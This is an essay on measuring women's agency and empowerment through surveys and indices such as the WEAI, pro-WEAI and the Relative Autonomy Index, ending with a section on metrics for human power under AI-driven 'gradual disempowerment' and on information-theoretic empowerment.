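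The surveys also cover a narrow range of matters. By asking about spouses and relatives, researchers treat the family as the main obstacle to a woman's agency and learn nothing about the influence of her employer, her landlord or the state. Meera, the nurse who wants the tannery closed, could score 6 out of 6 and have no power over the tannery.

Husbands and wives often disagree about who decides. In *The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index*, Alkire, Meinzen-Dick and colleagues (2013) compared the answers of men and women from the same households in Bangladesh, Guatemala and Uganda. The answers matched exactly in 43% of cases, as when a husband said that he alone decided and his wife agreed. They contradicted each other completely in 28%, as when both claimed to have made the same decision alone. The researchers conclude that couples are more likely to agree than to contradict each other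 completely. Still, in the 57% of cases without an exact match, a survey of only one spouse would have produced an answer that depended on which spouse was interviewed.

Donald, Koolwal and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Women's Agency*, treat such disagreements in sub-Saharan Africa as possible evidence about how couples make decisions, not just as errors. If a wife says that she and her husband decide together, and he says that he decides alone, she may have influence that he doesn't notice or doesn't like to admit, or she may be exaggerating. The disagreement doesn't show which of them is right, but it does show that the usual question is unreliable for that household.

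Donald and colleagues divide agency into setting goals, believing one can achieve them, and acting on them. Questions about who decides mainly concern acting on goals. To study how people set goals, the researchers tested vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people or situations that respondents judge. Goal-setting matters for someone like Josie, whose family's low expectations had shaped her ambitions before she decided to leave school.

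### Questions about power in general

In the "Ladder of Power" question, from the World Bank study *Moving Out of Poverty*, interviewers ask people to imagine a ladder with ten steps. People on the bottom step are completely powerless and without rights, and those on the top step have a lot of power and rights. Respondents say which step they are on now and which they were on ten years ago.

Asking respondents to choose a step on a ladder takes very little time, but Alkire objects that nobody knows what they have in mind when they answer. One may be thinking of her husband, another of the government, and a third may be roughly averaging every part of life. A woman may also have great authority as a mother, be unable to take a job because of social conventions, and have recently started to vote, and a single step on the ladder doesn't show these differences.

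In 2007, after reviewing hundreds of existing indicators, Solava Ibrahim and Alkire proposed a shortlist of questions that researchers could use in many countries. The shortlist covers control over everyday decisions, household decisions, people's motives for what they do, and their ability to change things in their own lives. It also includes a question about whether people like the respondent can generally change things in their community if they want to, with answers ranging from "very easily" to "not at all".

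The community question is unusual because it asks about a result outside respondents' own homes and doesn't require them to bring it about alone. Meera could answer it with the tannery in mind. Alkire and colleagues tried the question in their three countries, counting everyone who thought change was possible, even with difficulty. The share was higher among men than women by 21.5 percentage points in Guatemala and 5.4 in Uganda, but in Bangladesh 62.7% of women and only 19.7% of men thought they could change things. The researchers judged the answers inconsistent and dropped the question.

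A surprising answer may still be correct. In the same Bangladeshi sample, men also seemed less comfortable than women speaking in public. About 40% of the men had a low overall score and were uncomfortable speaking in public, compared with 28% of the women. The researchers kept the question about public speaking. Perhaps the men really felt less able to influence their community, or perhaps men and women understood both questions differently. To find out, someone would have had to ask them what kinds of change they had in mind.

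The psychologist Albert Bandura developed more detailed questions, in which respondents rate how certain they are that they could achieve something. In a practice question, they consider whether they could lift objects weighing from 5 to 1,000 pounds. Bandura also studied "proxy" agency, in which people get someone with more expertise or influence to act for them, and "collective" agency, in which people work together to achieve things they could not achieve alone. He noted that talented individuals may perform badly as a team, so a team's confidence is not simply the sum of its members' confidence.

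Alkire thinks that Bandura's proxy and collective questions are a promising way to measure effective power, since neither requires the respondent to be in control. But the answers show only what respondents believe about their power. A man may be mistakenly sure that his local councillor will help him, and residents may not know that their wishes decide how the authorities deal with an epidemic.

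### The Relative Autonomy Index

None of the questions above establishes whether people value what they are doing. The Relative Autonomy Index addresses this. It comes from the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, who regard people as autonomous when they act willingly and endorse their own actions. Their original method covers four kinds of motive. The version that Alkire and colleagues used in farming households has three, and respondents rate how true each is of them from 1 (never true) to 4 (always true):

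- **Trouble:** they would get into trouble with someone if they acted differently.
- **Disapproval:** they want to stop others from thinking poorly of them.
- **Own values:** they personally think it is the right thing to do.

The score for each area of life is

RAI = 3 × (own values) − 2 × (trouble) − 1 × (disapproval)

and can run from −9 to 9. Rupa, an imaginary farmer in Bangladesh, might give these answers about two parts of her work:

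| | Trouble | Disapproval | Own values | RAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which crops to grow | 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 − 4 − 3 = 5 |
| When to take crops to market | 4 | 3 | 3 | 9 − 8 − 3 = −2 |

Rupa chooses her crops mostly by what she thinks is right, but fear of trouble has more influence on when she goes to market. If her husband asked her opinion on both decisions, a survey question about who makes them might not show this difference.

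The weights add up to zero, so people who give the same answer to all three statements score 0. This prevents respondents from getting a high score just by agreeing with everything. It also means that a woman who always acts from fear, worries about gossip and thinks she is doing the right thing gets the same score as a woman for whom none of these is ever true.

The index can also detect limits on women who live without men. A widow may make every decision on her farm and still feel that custom leaves her no choice, and she could report this in her answers about trouble and disapproval.

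But people do not always know their own motives. Judge and Walton give the example of a woman who says that having children was entirely her own decision, without recognising how far social expectations had shaped it. Alkire found a similar problem in the Indian state of Kerala, where most of the women in a study deeply valued their household duties as part of being a good and responsible woman. The researchers wondered how far these values had adapted to a life in which women could not avoid housework. The index cannot show this, because a woman whose values have adapted will sincerely report that she is following her own values.

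Interviewers in the three-country trial did not carry out this part of the survey accurately in any of the countries, and the researchers could repeat it, by phone, only in Bangladesh. They expected that people who feared trouble would also tend to fear disapproval, and that both fears would be weaker in people who acted on their own values. The Bangladeshi answers fitted these expectations, but in Guatemala people who rated one motive highly tended to rate all three highly.

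Alkire and colleagues also report that, in matters such as health and religion, autonomy distinguished empowered from disempowered women better than decision-making did. The average difference between the two groups was 29.7% for autonomy and 6.0% for decision-making in Guatemala, and 12.7% and 9.2% in Uganda. But the autonomy data from these two countries are doubtful. The pattern was weaker and more varied in Bangladesh, where the data are better, so these results are not strong evidence for the index.

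Even accurate answers would not always show how much power a person has. Sen describes a man whose religion is the one the state enforces. This man could truthfully say that he acts only on his own values, and he would score 9 despite having little power over religious policy.

### The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index

The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index (WEAI) brings many of these questions together. The US Agency for International Development, the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative, which Alkire led, launched it in 2012. The American government had commissioned the index to track the effects of its food programme, Feed the Future. Interviewers question the main female and main male decision-makers in each household, and researchers mark each person as adequate or inadequate on ten indicators.

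| Domain | What a person needs to be adequate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Production | A say in at least two types of farming decision, or the ability to make them if they wanted to | 1/10 |
| | A Relative Autonomy Index above 1 in at least one of five areas | 1/10 |
| Resources | Sole or joint ownership of a major asset | 1/15 |
| | A right to buy, sell, rent out or give away a farm asset | 1/15 |
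| | A part in at least one decision about a loan | 1/15 |
| Income | A say in how income is used, beyond minor household spending | 1/5 |
| Leadership | Membership of a community group | 1/10 |
| | Some ease in speaking in public | 1/10 |
| Time | No more than 10.5 hours of work in the past day | 1/10 |
| | A score of at least 5 out of 10 for satisfaction with leisure | 1/10 |

A person counts as empowered if the indicators on which they are adequate have a total weight of at least 80%. Suppose Rupa is adequate on everything except loans, group membership and public speaking. Her inadequacy score is

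1/15 + 1/10 + 1/10 = 0.27

which is above the limit of 0.20, so she is disempowered. If she joins a burial society, which counts as a community group, her score falls to 0.17 and she becomes empowered. The researchers then ignore her two remaining inadequacies. Her contribution to the index therefore rises from 0.73 to 1, though group membership has a weight of only 0.10. A project manager who wanted a better result would do well to look for women just below the line.

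The five-domain score for a whole region is

5DE = 1 − H × A

where H is the proportion of women who are disempowered and A is their average inadequacy score. In the part of Bangladesh where Alkire and colleagues tested the index, H was 61.0% and A was 41.6%, so 5DE = 1 − 0.610 × 0.416 = 0.746.

The Gender Parity Index (GPI) compares each woman with the man in her household. A household lacks parity if the woman is disempowered and has a higher inadequacy score than the man. If her score is w and his is m, the gap between them is

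(w − m) / (1 − m)

with any score below 0.20 raised to 0.20. Before Rupa joins the burial society, and with a husband who is adequate on everything, the gap is (0.27 − 0.20)/0.80, or about 8%. The GPI is 1 minus the proportion of households without parity times their average gap. In Bangladesh this was 1 − 0.402 × 0.252 = 0.899. The final index is then

WEAI = 0.9 × 5DE + 0.1 × GPI = 0.9 × 0.746 + 0.1 × 0.899 = 0.761

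or 0.762 in the published results, which use unrounded figures. The Guatemalan sample scored 0.702 and the Ugandan sample 0.800. All three samples came from particular districts, so these are not national scores.

Alkire and colleagues admit that the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 are somewhat arbitrary. These weights also make the WEAI insensitive to inequality within households. If every household in the Bangladeshi sample reached parity and the five-domain score stayed the same, the WEAI would rise by only 0.01.

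The separate indicators are more informative. In the Bangladeshi sample, similar shares of men (59.8%) and women (61.0%) were disempowered, but for different reasons. Lack of control over income accounted for 19.5% of women's disempowerment and 2.6% of men's, while weak leadership accounted for 30.6% of women's and 44.3% of men's.

Some of the indicators are questionable. For example, a woman whose household has not borrowed in the past year counts as inadequate on loans, even if nobody in it wanted to borrow. This rule applied to half the women in Bangladesh and about three-quarters of those in Guatemala. Alkire and colleagues planned to add questions about why households had not borrowed.

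The time domain has a fifth of the total weight, but workload and leisure are closer to well-being than to agency. The researchers include them partly because women with less domestic work have more freedom to choose what to do. That is reasonable, but a new water pump could then raise a woman's "empowerment" even if nobody had asked her whether she wanted one. Interviewers recorded only the previous day's work, and for about a quarter of respondents that day was a holiday or other non-working day. Men in Bangladesh and Guatemala were less satisfied with their leisure than women were, possibly because the women had learned to expect less.

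One topic in the original questionnaire came close to covering goals beyond a person's own life. Interviewers asked whether people had given money or time to local roads or a place of worship, helped a family with a sick member, or looked after another family's children. The researchers left these answers out to focus on agriculture. The answers would have recorded what people did for others rather than what they had the power to do, but no other part of the questionnaire covers help for other families.

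Gram, Morrison and Skordis-Worrall (2018), in *Organising Concepts of ‘Women’s Empowerment’ for Measurement*, object to adding up such different things. They imagine a young wife in Nepal whose husband suggests that she give up university and stay at home with their future child. One researcher may call this disempowering because she would depend on his income. Another may call it empowering because he is relieving her of the strain of combining study and childcare. Averaging these contradictory judgements would not produce a better one. Gram and colleagues recommend choosing one idea of empowerment as the main measure, explaining the choice, and using the others to check how much the results depend on it.

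This is good advice for ideas that conflict. It applies less to parts of the WEAI such as control over income and the right to sell land, because a woman can have both and a project may reasonably want to increase both. But a single total still makes it hard to see when someone has gained one and lost the other.

### The project-level and official versions

In *The Abbreviated Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index (A-WEAI)*, Malapit, Pinkstaff and colleagues (2017) tested revised versions of the parts of the WEAI that were difficult to use in the field. Their shorter index has the same five domains but only six indicators. It omits the Relative Autonomy Index, the only part of the WEAI that directly covered people's reasons for acting as they do.

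Autonomy returned in the project-level version, pro-WEAI, which Malapit, Quisumbing and colleagues (2019), in *Development of the project-level Women’s Empowerment in Agriculture Index (pro-WEAI)*, designed for evaluating development projects. It has twelve indicators with equal weights, divided among three kinds of agency:

- **Intrinsic agency**, or "power within", covers autonomy in the use of income, belief in one's own abilities, rejection of violence against wives, and respect between household members.
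- **Instrumental agency**, or "power to", covers farming and other livelihood decisions, ownership of assets, financial services, control over income, workload, and visits to important places.
- **Collective agency**, or "power with", covers membership of any group and membership of a group that has influence in the community.

A person counts as empowered if they are adequate on at least nine of the twelve indicators. The final formula is the WEAI's, with the three-domain score replacing the five-domain one.

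The indicator for influential groups is an advance, since belonging to a group achieves little if the group can't change anything. But only two of the twelve indicators measure collective agency, so a woman can fail both and still count as empowered. Meera might pass every indicator about her own household yet belong to no organisation that the town council would listen to.

It is also risky to assume that collective agency adds to individual agency. Gram and colleagues describe women's microcredit groups in which every member is liable for the others' loans. These groups achieve high repayment rates partly through shame and pressure to conform, and researchers have reported verbal harassment and suicides among indebted borrowers. A borrower in such a group may count as adequate on group membership because of an arrangement that makes her less free.

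The newest version, the Women's Empowerment Metric for National Statistical Systems (WEMNS), is for official statistics. IFPRI, Emory University, Oxford University and the World Bank developed it with partners in Bangladesh, Guatemala, Malawi and Nepal. It is suitable for towns as well as farming areas. IFPRI's *Women's Empowerment Measurement Tools* (2025) gives the launch date as 2023 and the interview time as less than 15 minutes. According to IFPRI's *What is WEMNS?*, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Tanzania have added it to their national agricultural surveys. Including it in national surveys could give researchers figures on agency for whole countries rather than for the areas where a project operates.

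### Which of Sen's features do the surveys cover?

The table below compares the main instruments against the features on Alkire's list. For Sen's requirement about value, it shows only whether each instrument lets respondents report that they value what they are doing.

| Instrument | Several areas of life? | Effective power? | Goals beyond one's own life? | What the person values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
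| Assets and schooling | No | No | No | No |
| Ladder of Power | No, one overall rating | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Who decides in the household | Yes, but only at home | No | No | No |
| The same, with "could you if you wished?" | Yes, but only at home | Partly | No | Partly |
| Changing things in the community | No | Partly, as a belief | Possibly | No |
| Relative Autonomy Index | Yes | No | Not as researchers have used it | Yes |
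| WEAI | Yes, mostly in farming | Partly | No | Partly, with a tenth of the weight |
| Pro-WEAI | Yes | Partly, through influential groups | No | Partly |

More recent work has not produced a measure of agency for goals beyond one's own life. In *Agency for Sustainable Development*, a review commissioned by UNDP, Patil and Rovenskaya (2024) looked for a measure of people's power to improve the lives of others, including future generations, and found none. As a very rough substitute, they suggest 1 divided by the product of a country's carbon intensity and its GDP. Carbon intensity is emissions per unit of GDP, so this equals 1 divided by the country's total emissions. A small country whose people were too poor to own cars would score higher than a large one whose citizens had voted to cut emissions and succeeded.

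Effective power is also hard to measure, because a person's answers don't show whether her wishes affected the outcome. An interviewer can ask Meera whether she wanted the tannery to close and whether it did, but her answers would be the same if it had closed because the owner went bankrupt. Researchers would need to ask people in many towns what they want before officials decide, then check whether towns with different wishes get different decisions. They would also have to find out why the officials acted, since officials may simply share their neighbours' opinions. Most of the evidence other than people's preferences would have to come from the town hall. Alkire accepts that measuring effective power requires analysing the situation and having some ability to predict what other people will do.

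## Do agency and well-being diverge in the data?

The link between agency and well-being ranges from moderate to almost nothing, depending heavily on what interviewers ask, so researchers can't measure one and ignore the other. People who rate themselves as powerful also tend to rate themselves as prosperous. But people who act on their own values, rather than from fear or to please others, are not noticeably happier than anyone else.

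### Power and prosperity in Russia

In late 2000, interviewers for the Russia Longitudinal Monitoring Survey asked the adults in about 3,800 households to place themselves on two nine-step ladders. One was much like the World Bank's Ladder of Power, and the other ran from the poorest people at the bottom to the rich at the top. Lokshin and Ravallion (2005) compared about 8,300 adults' positions on the two ladders in *Rich and powerful?*, and also reported the results in a chapter of Narayan's *Measuring Empowerment* (2005). Hardly anyone chose the top two steps of either ladder, so the two economists merged the top three, leaving seven.

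About 40% of people chose the same step on both ladders. Another 42% put themselves lower for power than for welfare, and 18% did the reverse. Lokshin and Ravallion measure the relationship with Cramer's V, which runs from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match), and get 0.34. This understates the relationship because Cramer's V ignores the order of the steps, so two answers one step apart count as no closer a match than two answers six steps apart. An ordinary correlation calculated from the same table is about 0.57. Squaring this gives 0.33, so one rating accounts for about a third of the variation in the other.

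Of the people on the bottom two steps for welfare, 80% were also on the bottom two for power, but only 48% of those on the bottom two steps for power were also on the bottom two for welfare. (Lokshin and Ravallion describe the overlap as about half in both directions, which does not fit their table.) Poverty was therefore a fairly good sign that a person felt powerless, but looking for powerless people only among the poor would have missed more than half of them.

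About 6,400 of the same adults had answered the same questions in October 1998, soon after a financial crisis. By 2000, 42.5% of them had moved up the power ladder. Of these, 63.5% had also moved up the welfare ladder and 14.1% had moved down it. Across the whole group, 13% moved in opposite directions on the two ladders.

Lokshin and Ravallion then estimated how each characteristic was related to each rating, holding the others constant. In the table below, a positive number means that people with the characteristic tended to choose a higher step.

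| Characteristic | Power | Economic welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Household income per person (the effect shrinks as income rises) | 1.270 | 2.363 |
| University degree, compared with high school only | 0.316 | 0.152 |
| Unemployed | −0.183 | −0.258 |
| Male | 0.056 | −0.014 |
| Living in the north or north-west, compared with Moscow or St Petersburg | −0.306 | −0.095 |

Income mattered about twice as much for welfare as for power, and the reverse was true of a degree. People living far from the country's two main cities tended to feel less powerful, but distance made little difference to how well off they felt. Men felt slightly more powerful than women with the same characteristics, though this gap disappeared after adjusting for self-rated health.

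Despite these differences, the economists found the two patterns strikingly similar. When they used the characteristics to predict each person's power and welfare, the two predictions correlated at 0.94 for women and 0.88 for men. They conclude that policies that raise people's welfare are likely to be very similar to those that raise their power.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The characteristics explain only a small part of either rating (about 0.14 for power and 0.16 for welfare, on a scale where 0 means they explain nothing). The predictions agree closely, but they miss most of what separates a person's power from their welfare. All the respondents also lived under the same national laws, so the survey could not show what would happen if those laws changed. The complaints process in Meera's town gave her power over the tannery without changing her income, age or education,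 so no one could have predicted that power from these facts alone.

### Acting on one's own values in Chad

The Russian respondents had to decide what "power" meant. Vaz, Pratley and Alkire (2015), in *Measuring Women's Autonomy in Chad Using the Relative Autonomy Index*, used more specific questions from a nationally representative 2012 survey of 6,232 women and 3,365 men aged 15 or older. Interviewers asked about people's motives in eight areas, including housework, paid work, major purchases, group membership and, for women only, feeding infants. They also asked how happy people were and how satisfied with their lives.

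The Relative Autonomy Index normally separates fear of trouble from fear of disapproval. The answers in Chad did not distinguish clearly between these, so the researchers combined them into one score for outside pressure and used

RAI = 3 × (own values) − 3 × (outside pressure)

The new scores had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the old ones in every area, so the results hardly changed. Women scored lower than men in six of the seven areas where the researchers could compare them. The exception was making major purchases, but few women made such purchases.

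People with more autonomy did not report greater satisfaction with life overall in any area, and in some areas they reported less. Both women and men who more willingly did housework or took part in groups were less happy on average. Autonomy was positively correlated with some narrower kinds of well-being, such as feeling competent and close to other people. Women with more autonomy were also more satisfied with their "free choice and control" over their lives, but these correlations were at most 0.10. The highest correlation between autonomy and any measure of well-being was 0.25.

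Random errors in people's answers may have hidden a stronger relationship. If two measures are unreliable, the correlation between them shrinks according to the formula

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

where a reliability of 1 means no random error. Most of the motive scores in Chad had a reliability between 0.6 and 0.9. If autonomy and well-being both had a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.42 would appear as 0.25. So the strongest relationship in Chad may have been moderate rather than weak. But random errors pull a correlation towards zero, and in samples of this size they are unlikely to turn a real positive relationship into a negative one.

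Adaptation may explain one of the negative results. Men who said they were out of work by choice were less satisfied with their lives and their dignity than other men without work. Vaz and colleagues suggest that men who have been unemployed for a long time may get used to it and come to describe it as what they want. If so, these men's autonomy scores rose because they had lowered their goals, which is the problem Burchardt identified in measures of how well people achieve their goals.

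### Wealth and schooling as substitutes

In Chad, wealth and schooling would have indicated agency for some men but not for women. Better-educated men had more autonomy in several areas, but women's autonomy was unrelated to their schooling. Women in poor households had less autonomy than other women in feeding infants, but about as much in everything else. In housework and paid work, a woman's age and whether she lived in a city predicted her autonomy better than her education or her household's spending did. In rural Bangladesh, by contrast, an earlier study found that men had more autonomy in households that spent more, and that women's autonomy was unrelated to their age.

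The first trials of the Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index led to a similar conclusion. Interviewers carried out the full survey in Bangladesh, Guatemala and Uganda between September and November 2011, according to IFPRI's *WEAI Instructional Guide* (2024). Alkire and her co-researchers compared the results with age, education, wealth and household hunger, and Vaz and colleagues report that none of these was strongly associated with empowerment in all three places. This is more surprising than the result from Chad, because owning a major asset counts towards a person's score on the index, which should have created some connection with wealth.

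When it launched the index, IFPRI (2012) announced that three-quarters of women in the wealthiest two-thirds of its Guatemalan sample were not yet empowered, and called wealth a poor indicator of empowerment. The figure shows that wealth is not enough, but judging whether it makes a difference also requires the rate for the poorest third. If nearly all the women in that group were disempowered, wealth would still be helping the others somewhat.

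Measures of women's empowerment do not agree well with one another. Vaz and colleagues describe a study by Sunita Kishor and Lekha Subaiya, who compared 23 indicators of empowerment using household surveys from 23 countries. Education, paid work and contact with the media were related to these indicators in different ways, and Kishor and Subaiya concluded that the indicators were not close substitutes for each other. A finding that agency does or does not go with well-being may therefore hold only for the kind of agency measured.

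Limits on agency that have nothing to do with poverty are easier to identify among people who all have enough money. *Developing an Instrument to Measure Autonomy* (Prasad-Aleyamma and Dutta, 2026) adapts the Relative Autonomy Index for middle-class women in Delhi. If two of these women have similar incomes but very different scores, the difference must come mainly from something other than income, such as their marriages, relatives or employers.

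### Comparing whole countries

National figures would be useful if agency and well-being diverged between societies rather than between individuals within a society. *Recoupling Economic and Social Prosperity* (Lima de Miranda and Snower, 2020) gives 35 countries separate scores for solidarity, agency, material gain and environmental sustainability (SAGE) from 2007 to 2017. It compares these scores to the dials in an aeroplane, where the correct altitude does not make up for a lack of fuel.

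Lima de Miranda and Snower measure material gain by GDP per head, which often moved differently from agency. In the United States, GDP per head rose from $49,856 to $53,356 over the decade, while the agency score rose only from 0.78 to 0.79. Germany's agency score rose from 0.80 to 0.91 as the country grew richer. Across all 35 countries, the correlation between agency and GDP per head fell during the decade, and they take this as evidence that people's agency was becoming detached from economic prosperity.

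But their agency score contains a good deal of well-being. It is the average of five standardised figures:

- how much income workers can expect to lose through unemployment
- the share of workers who are self-employed without staff or who work for their families
- life expectancy
- average years of schooling
- confidence in the national government

Life expectancy and schooling are also two of the three parts of the Human Development Index. Lima de Miranda and Snower include life expectancy because people need good health and working conditions to make empowered decisions. But by that reasoning, life expectancy is a condition for agency rather than a measure of it.

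The problem is worse for Brazil, China, India, Russia and South Africa. The researchers lacked data on unemployment risk and confidence in government for these countries, so two of the three remaining figures come from the Human Development Index. South Africa's agency score rose from 0.45 to 0.60 while its GDP per head stagnated, but most of the rise came from longer lives and more schooling. South Africans' well-being had improved faster than their incomes, but this doesn't show whether they had also gained power.

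The average can also hide a loss. Americans' confidence in their national government fell sharply over the decade, but the other four figures offset the drop, so the country's agency score barely changed. Confidence in government is a doubtful measure of power, since citizens may trust a government that ignores them, but it was the only one of the five figures that concerned the relationship between citizens and the state.

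The correlations for individual countries need caution too. Germany's correlation between agency and GDP per head was 0.83, but it was calculated from eleven annual figures. Any two things that rise fairly steadily for eleven years will be highly correlated, even if they have nothing to do with each other.

UNDP's 2023/24 *Human Development Report* took a more direct approach, using survey answers about perceived control. About half of people worldwide said they had little or no control over their lives, and more than two-thirds thought they had little influence over their government's decisions. If the two figures describe comparable groups of people, at least one person in six felt in control of their own life but unable to influence the government. A question about life in general would not identify these people. Both figures record beliefs about power, though, and neither shows whether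 the people who felt powerless were also badly off.

### Three explanations for a high correlation

Even if people with more agency nearly always had higher well-being, researchers would need to know why before using one number for both. Agency might cause well-being, wealth might cause both, or the questions about agency and well-being might measure the same thing.

There is some evidence that agency improves people's lives. Lokshin and Ravallion cite a Swiss study by the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer, who found that people rated their own welfare higher when they could influence local politics. Hicks (2004), in *Inequalities, Agency, and Well-being*, points out that the benefits may go to somebody else. When women gain agency, for instance, their children are often better off. A survey that compares each woman's agency only with her own satisfaction would miss this benefit, and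 could show a low correlation even where agency did a great deal of good.

Data from Russia provide some evidence against a simple causal link. Lokshin and Ravallion checked whether people's ratings of their own power and welfare in 1995 helped to predict their ratings in 2000. With other characteristics held equal, people who had felt powerful in 1995 felt less well off in 2000, and people who had felt well off in 1995 felt neither more nor less powerful. They suspect that the move to a market economy had reduced the welfare of people who used to have power, so the result might have been different in a stable country.

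Wealth alone could also produce a correlation. A rich woman can pay for a good doctor and a good lawyer, so she may be both healthier and more influential than a poor woman, even if her influence does nothing for her health. Hicks makes a similar argument about illiteracy and illness, which reduce both well-being and agency. Lokshin and Ravallion tested how much income mattered by simulating a Russia in which everyone had the same income. The share of people on the lowest step of the power ladder fell only slightly, and the effect on the welfare ladder was only a little larger. Income differences therefore explain some of the link between power and welfare in Russia, but probably not most of it.

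The two Russian questions were also very alike. Both asked people to place themselves on an imaginary ladder, so cheerful people may have chosen higher steps on both than gloomy people did. The changes between 1998 and 2000 make it unlikely that permanent differences in personality explain the whole correlation, but a good or bad month could still have affected both answers. People who thought they were in poor health, or expected the future to be worse, rated themselves lower on both ladders, as we would expect if a general outlook on life affected every answer.

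In Chad, interviewers asked about agency with a ladder as well as with questions about motives. The two measures were unrelated in every area of life, for both women and men, so at least one of them must be measuring something other than agency as a whole. Vaz and colleagues suspect that the ladder partly reflects optimism, extroversion, and how people in different cultures use such scales. If they are right, the moderate correlation in Russia probably overstates how closely power and welfare are connected.

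Each explanation has different consequences for using a single number. If two questions measure the same outlook on life, asking both teaches researchers little about agency. If wealth causes both agency and well-being, the number will be misleading whenever people gain money without gaining power, like the subjects of Pettit's generous potentate. If agency causes well-being, then well-being is still only a rough guide to agency, because a good harvest or a new vaccine would also improve people's lives.

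### What people will pay to decide

Surveys cannot easily show whether people value making decisions for its own sake or only for the results. A manager may refuse to delegate only because she thinks she will choose better than her staff. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports an experiment designed to separate these motives.

Participants played ten rounds in pairs. In each round, one of them (the "principal") began with the right to decide about a project and could pass that right to the other (the "agent"). Whoever held the right chose one of two versions of the project and a level of effort. More effort made success more likely but cost the decider more money. The principal generally earned more from one version and the agent from the other.

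The principal stated the lowest effort she would accept from the agent in order to delegate the decision. If the agent had chosen at least that much, the agent decided, and otherwise the principal did. At exactly her minimum, she should have been indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it. Each option was by then equivalent to a lottery with known prizes and probabilities. Later, the researchers asked her how much each lottery was worth to her, without mentioning the game.

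If she cared only about the results, the two lotteries should have been worth the same. If she also valued deciding, she would have kept the decision even when this gave her a somewhat worse lottery, so that

value of the lottery if she decides + value of deciding = value of the lottery if the agent decides

On average, principals valued the agent's lottery 16.7% more than their own. A principal whose own lottery was worth 100 points would therefore have turned down one worth almost 117 to keep the decision. Bartling and colleagues found a positive value of deciding for most participants and in all ten versions of the game. This value was higher when more money was at stake, so people were not just giving up a small fixed sum for the pleasure of being in charge. It was also higher when the agent's interests were closer to the principal's, which makes it hard to explain as a fear of hostile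 agents.

Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, investigated why people pay this premium. In experiments in France and Japan, they separated the desires for power over others, independence from others, and self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control, but only self-reliance had a significant effect. This is a problem for the view that effective power is always as good as control. Meera has effective power if officials close the tannery because she wants it closed, but she has not relied on herself to close it.

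These experiments separate the value of deciding from the value of the money at stake, but not from well-being. If people enjoy making their own decisions, that enjoyment is part of their well-being. The participants were also deciding about small projects in a laboratory, so we cannot infer from their choices how much they would give up for a say over a river or a law.

A field study in North Macedonia came closer to ordinary life. Ingvild Almås and colleagues (2018) measured how much money women in poor households would give up to receive a payment themselves instead of having it go to their partners. For example, a woman who would rather receive 80 euros herself than have her husband receive 100 is giving up 20 euros to control the other 80. The government was already paying poor families to keep their children in secondary school, and had randomly chosen which municipalities would offer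 this money to mothers and which to heads of household. Women in the municipalities that offered it to mothers were willing to give up less.

Almås and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the payments had empowered women, because a woman who already controls some money has less reason to buy more control. On this interpretation, a woman who pays a high price for control does so because she has little say at home, not because she especially likes making decisions. Bartling and colleagues measured something different, since the Macedonian women may have wanted the money mainly because they would spend it differently from their husbands. A mother who gives up a fifth of a payment so that she can spend the rest on her children's schooling makes her household poorer and may have no more for herself, but she is better able to do what she thinks is important.

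## Which AI metrics track people's power and not their welfare?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) warns that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces them, even if no AI system tries to seize power. People influence all three deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Governments and companies also serve people because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work, a government could live on taxes from AI profits and would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some states that live on oil revenue. Automated police and armies would also remove a check on rulers, since human police and soldiers can refuse orders.

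In the worst version of this future, people struggle to meet basic needs, and ordinary measures of welfare would reveal the problem. A milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment", is harder to detect. People have plenty of money, crime falls and public services improve, but people's wishes have less and less effect on what companies and governments do. The Human Development Index would probably rise, even though people would be in much the same position as the subjects of Pettit's generous potentate. To detect their loss of influence, researchers would need a measure that doesn't rise just because people are better off.

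*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The measure is still useful to someone who doubts that assumption, because without such a measure it would be hard to tell whether the scenario was coming true.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking several statistics, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI systems, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and how much popular content people still create. Most of these concern control, which can differ from effective power. If an AI system buys exactly what a firm's owners would have bought, the owners have given up control but kept effective power. A minister who signs whatever an AI adviser drafts may have little effective power despite keeping formal control.

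To measure effective power, researchers have to find out whether outcomes would change if people wanted something else. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a formula that comes close to testing this, but works it out only for small imaginary situations. The studies of real chatbots mostly cover who makes a decision, or whether people act on their own values.

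### Empowerment as information

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined "empowerment" as how much an agent's actions can determine what happens next. Suppose a woman can press one of four buttons, and each opens a different door. Anyone who sees which door is open can tell which of the four buttons she pressed, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If every button opens the same door, or if a door opens at random, her choice makes no difference and her empowerment is 0 bits.

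In symbols,

empowerment = max I(a; s′)

where a is her action, s′ is the state of the world that results, and I(a; s′) is how much we learn about one of them by knowing the other. The maximum is over all the ways she could mix her actions. Engineers call this quantity "channel capacity" and use the same mathematics to work out how much data a telephone line can carry.

Under this definition, empowerment does not depend on welfare at all. If a machine serves the woman an excellent meal whichever button she presses, the meal adds nothing to her empowerment. Some researchers have proposed tasking AI systems with raising their users' empowerment in this sense.

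Heitzig and Potham object that channel capacity doesn't measure whether people can attain their goals. Suppose the four buttons have no labels. The woman's choice still determines which door opens, so her empowerment is still 2 bits, but she has only one chance in four of opening the door she wants.

### The chance of attaining each possible goal

Heitzig and Potham start from goals instead. A goal can be any condition of the world, such as "Meera is healthy" or "the tannery is closed". For each possible goal g, they define C(g) as the person's chance of attaining it if they pursue it, with a deduction for delay. If the goal is already attained, C = 1. Otherwise,

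C now = γ × the average value of C at the next step

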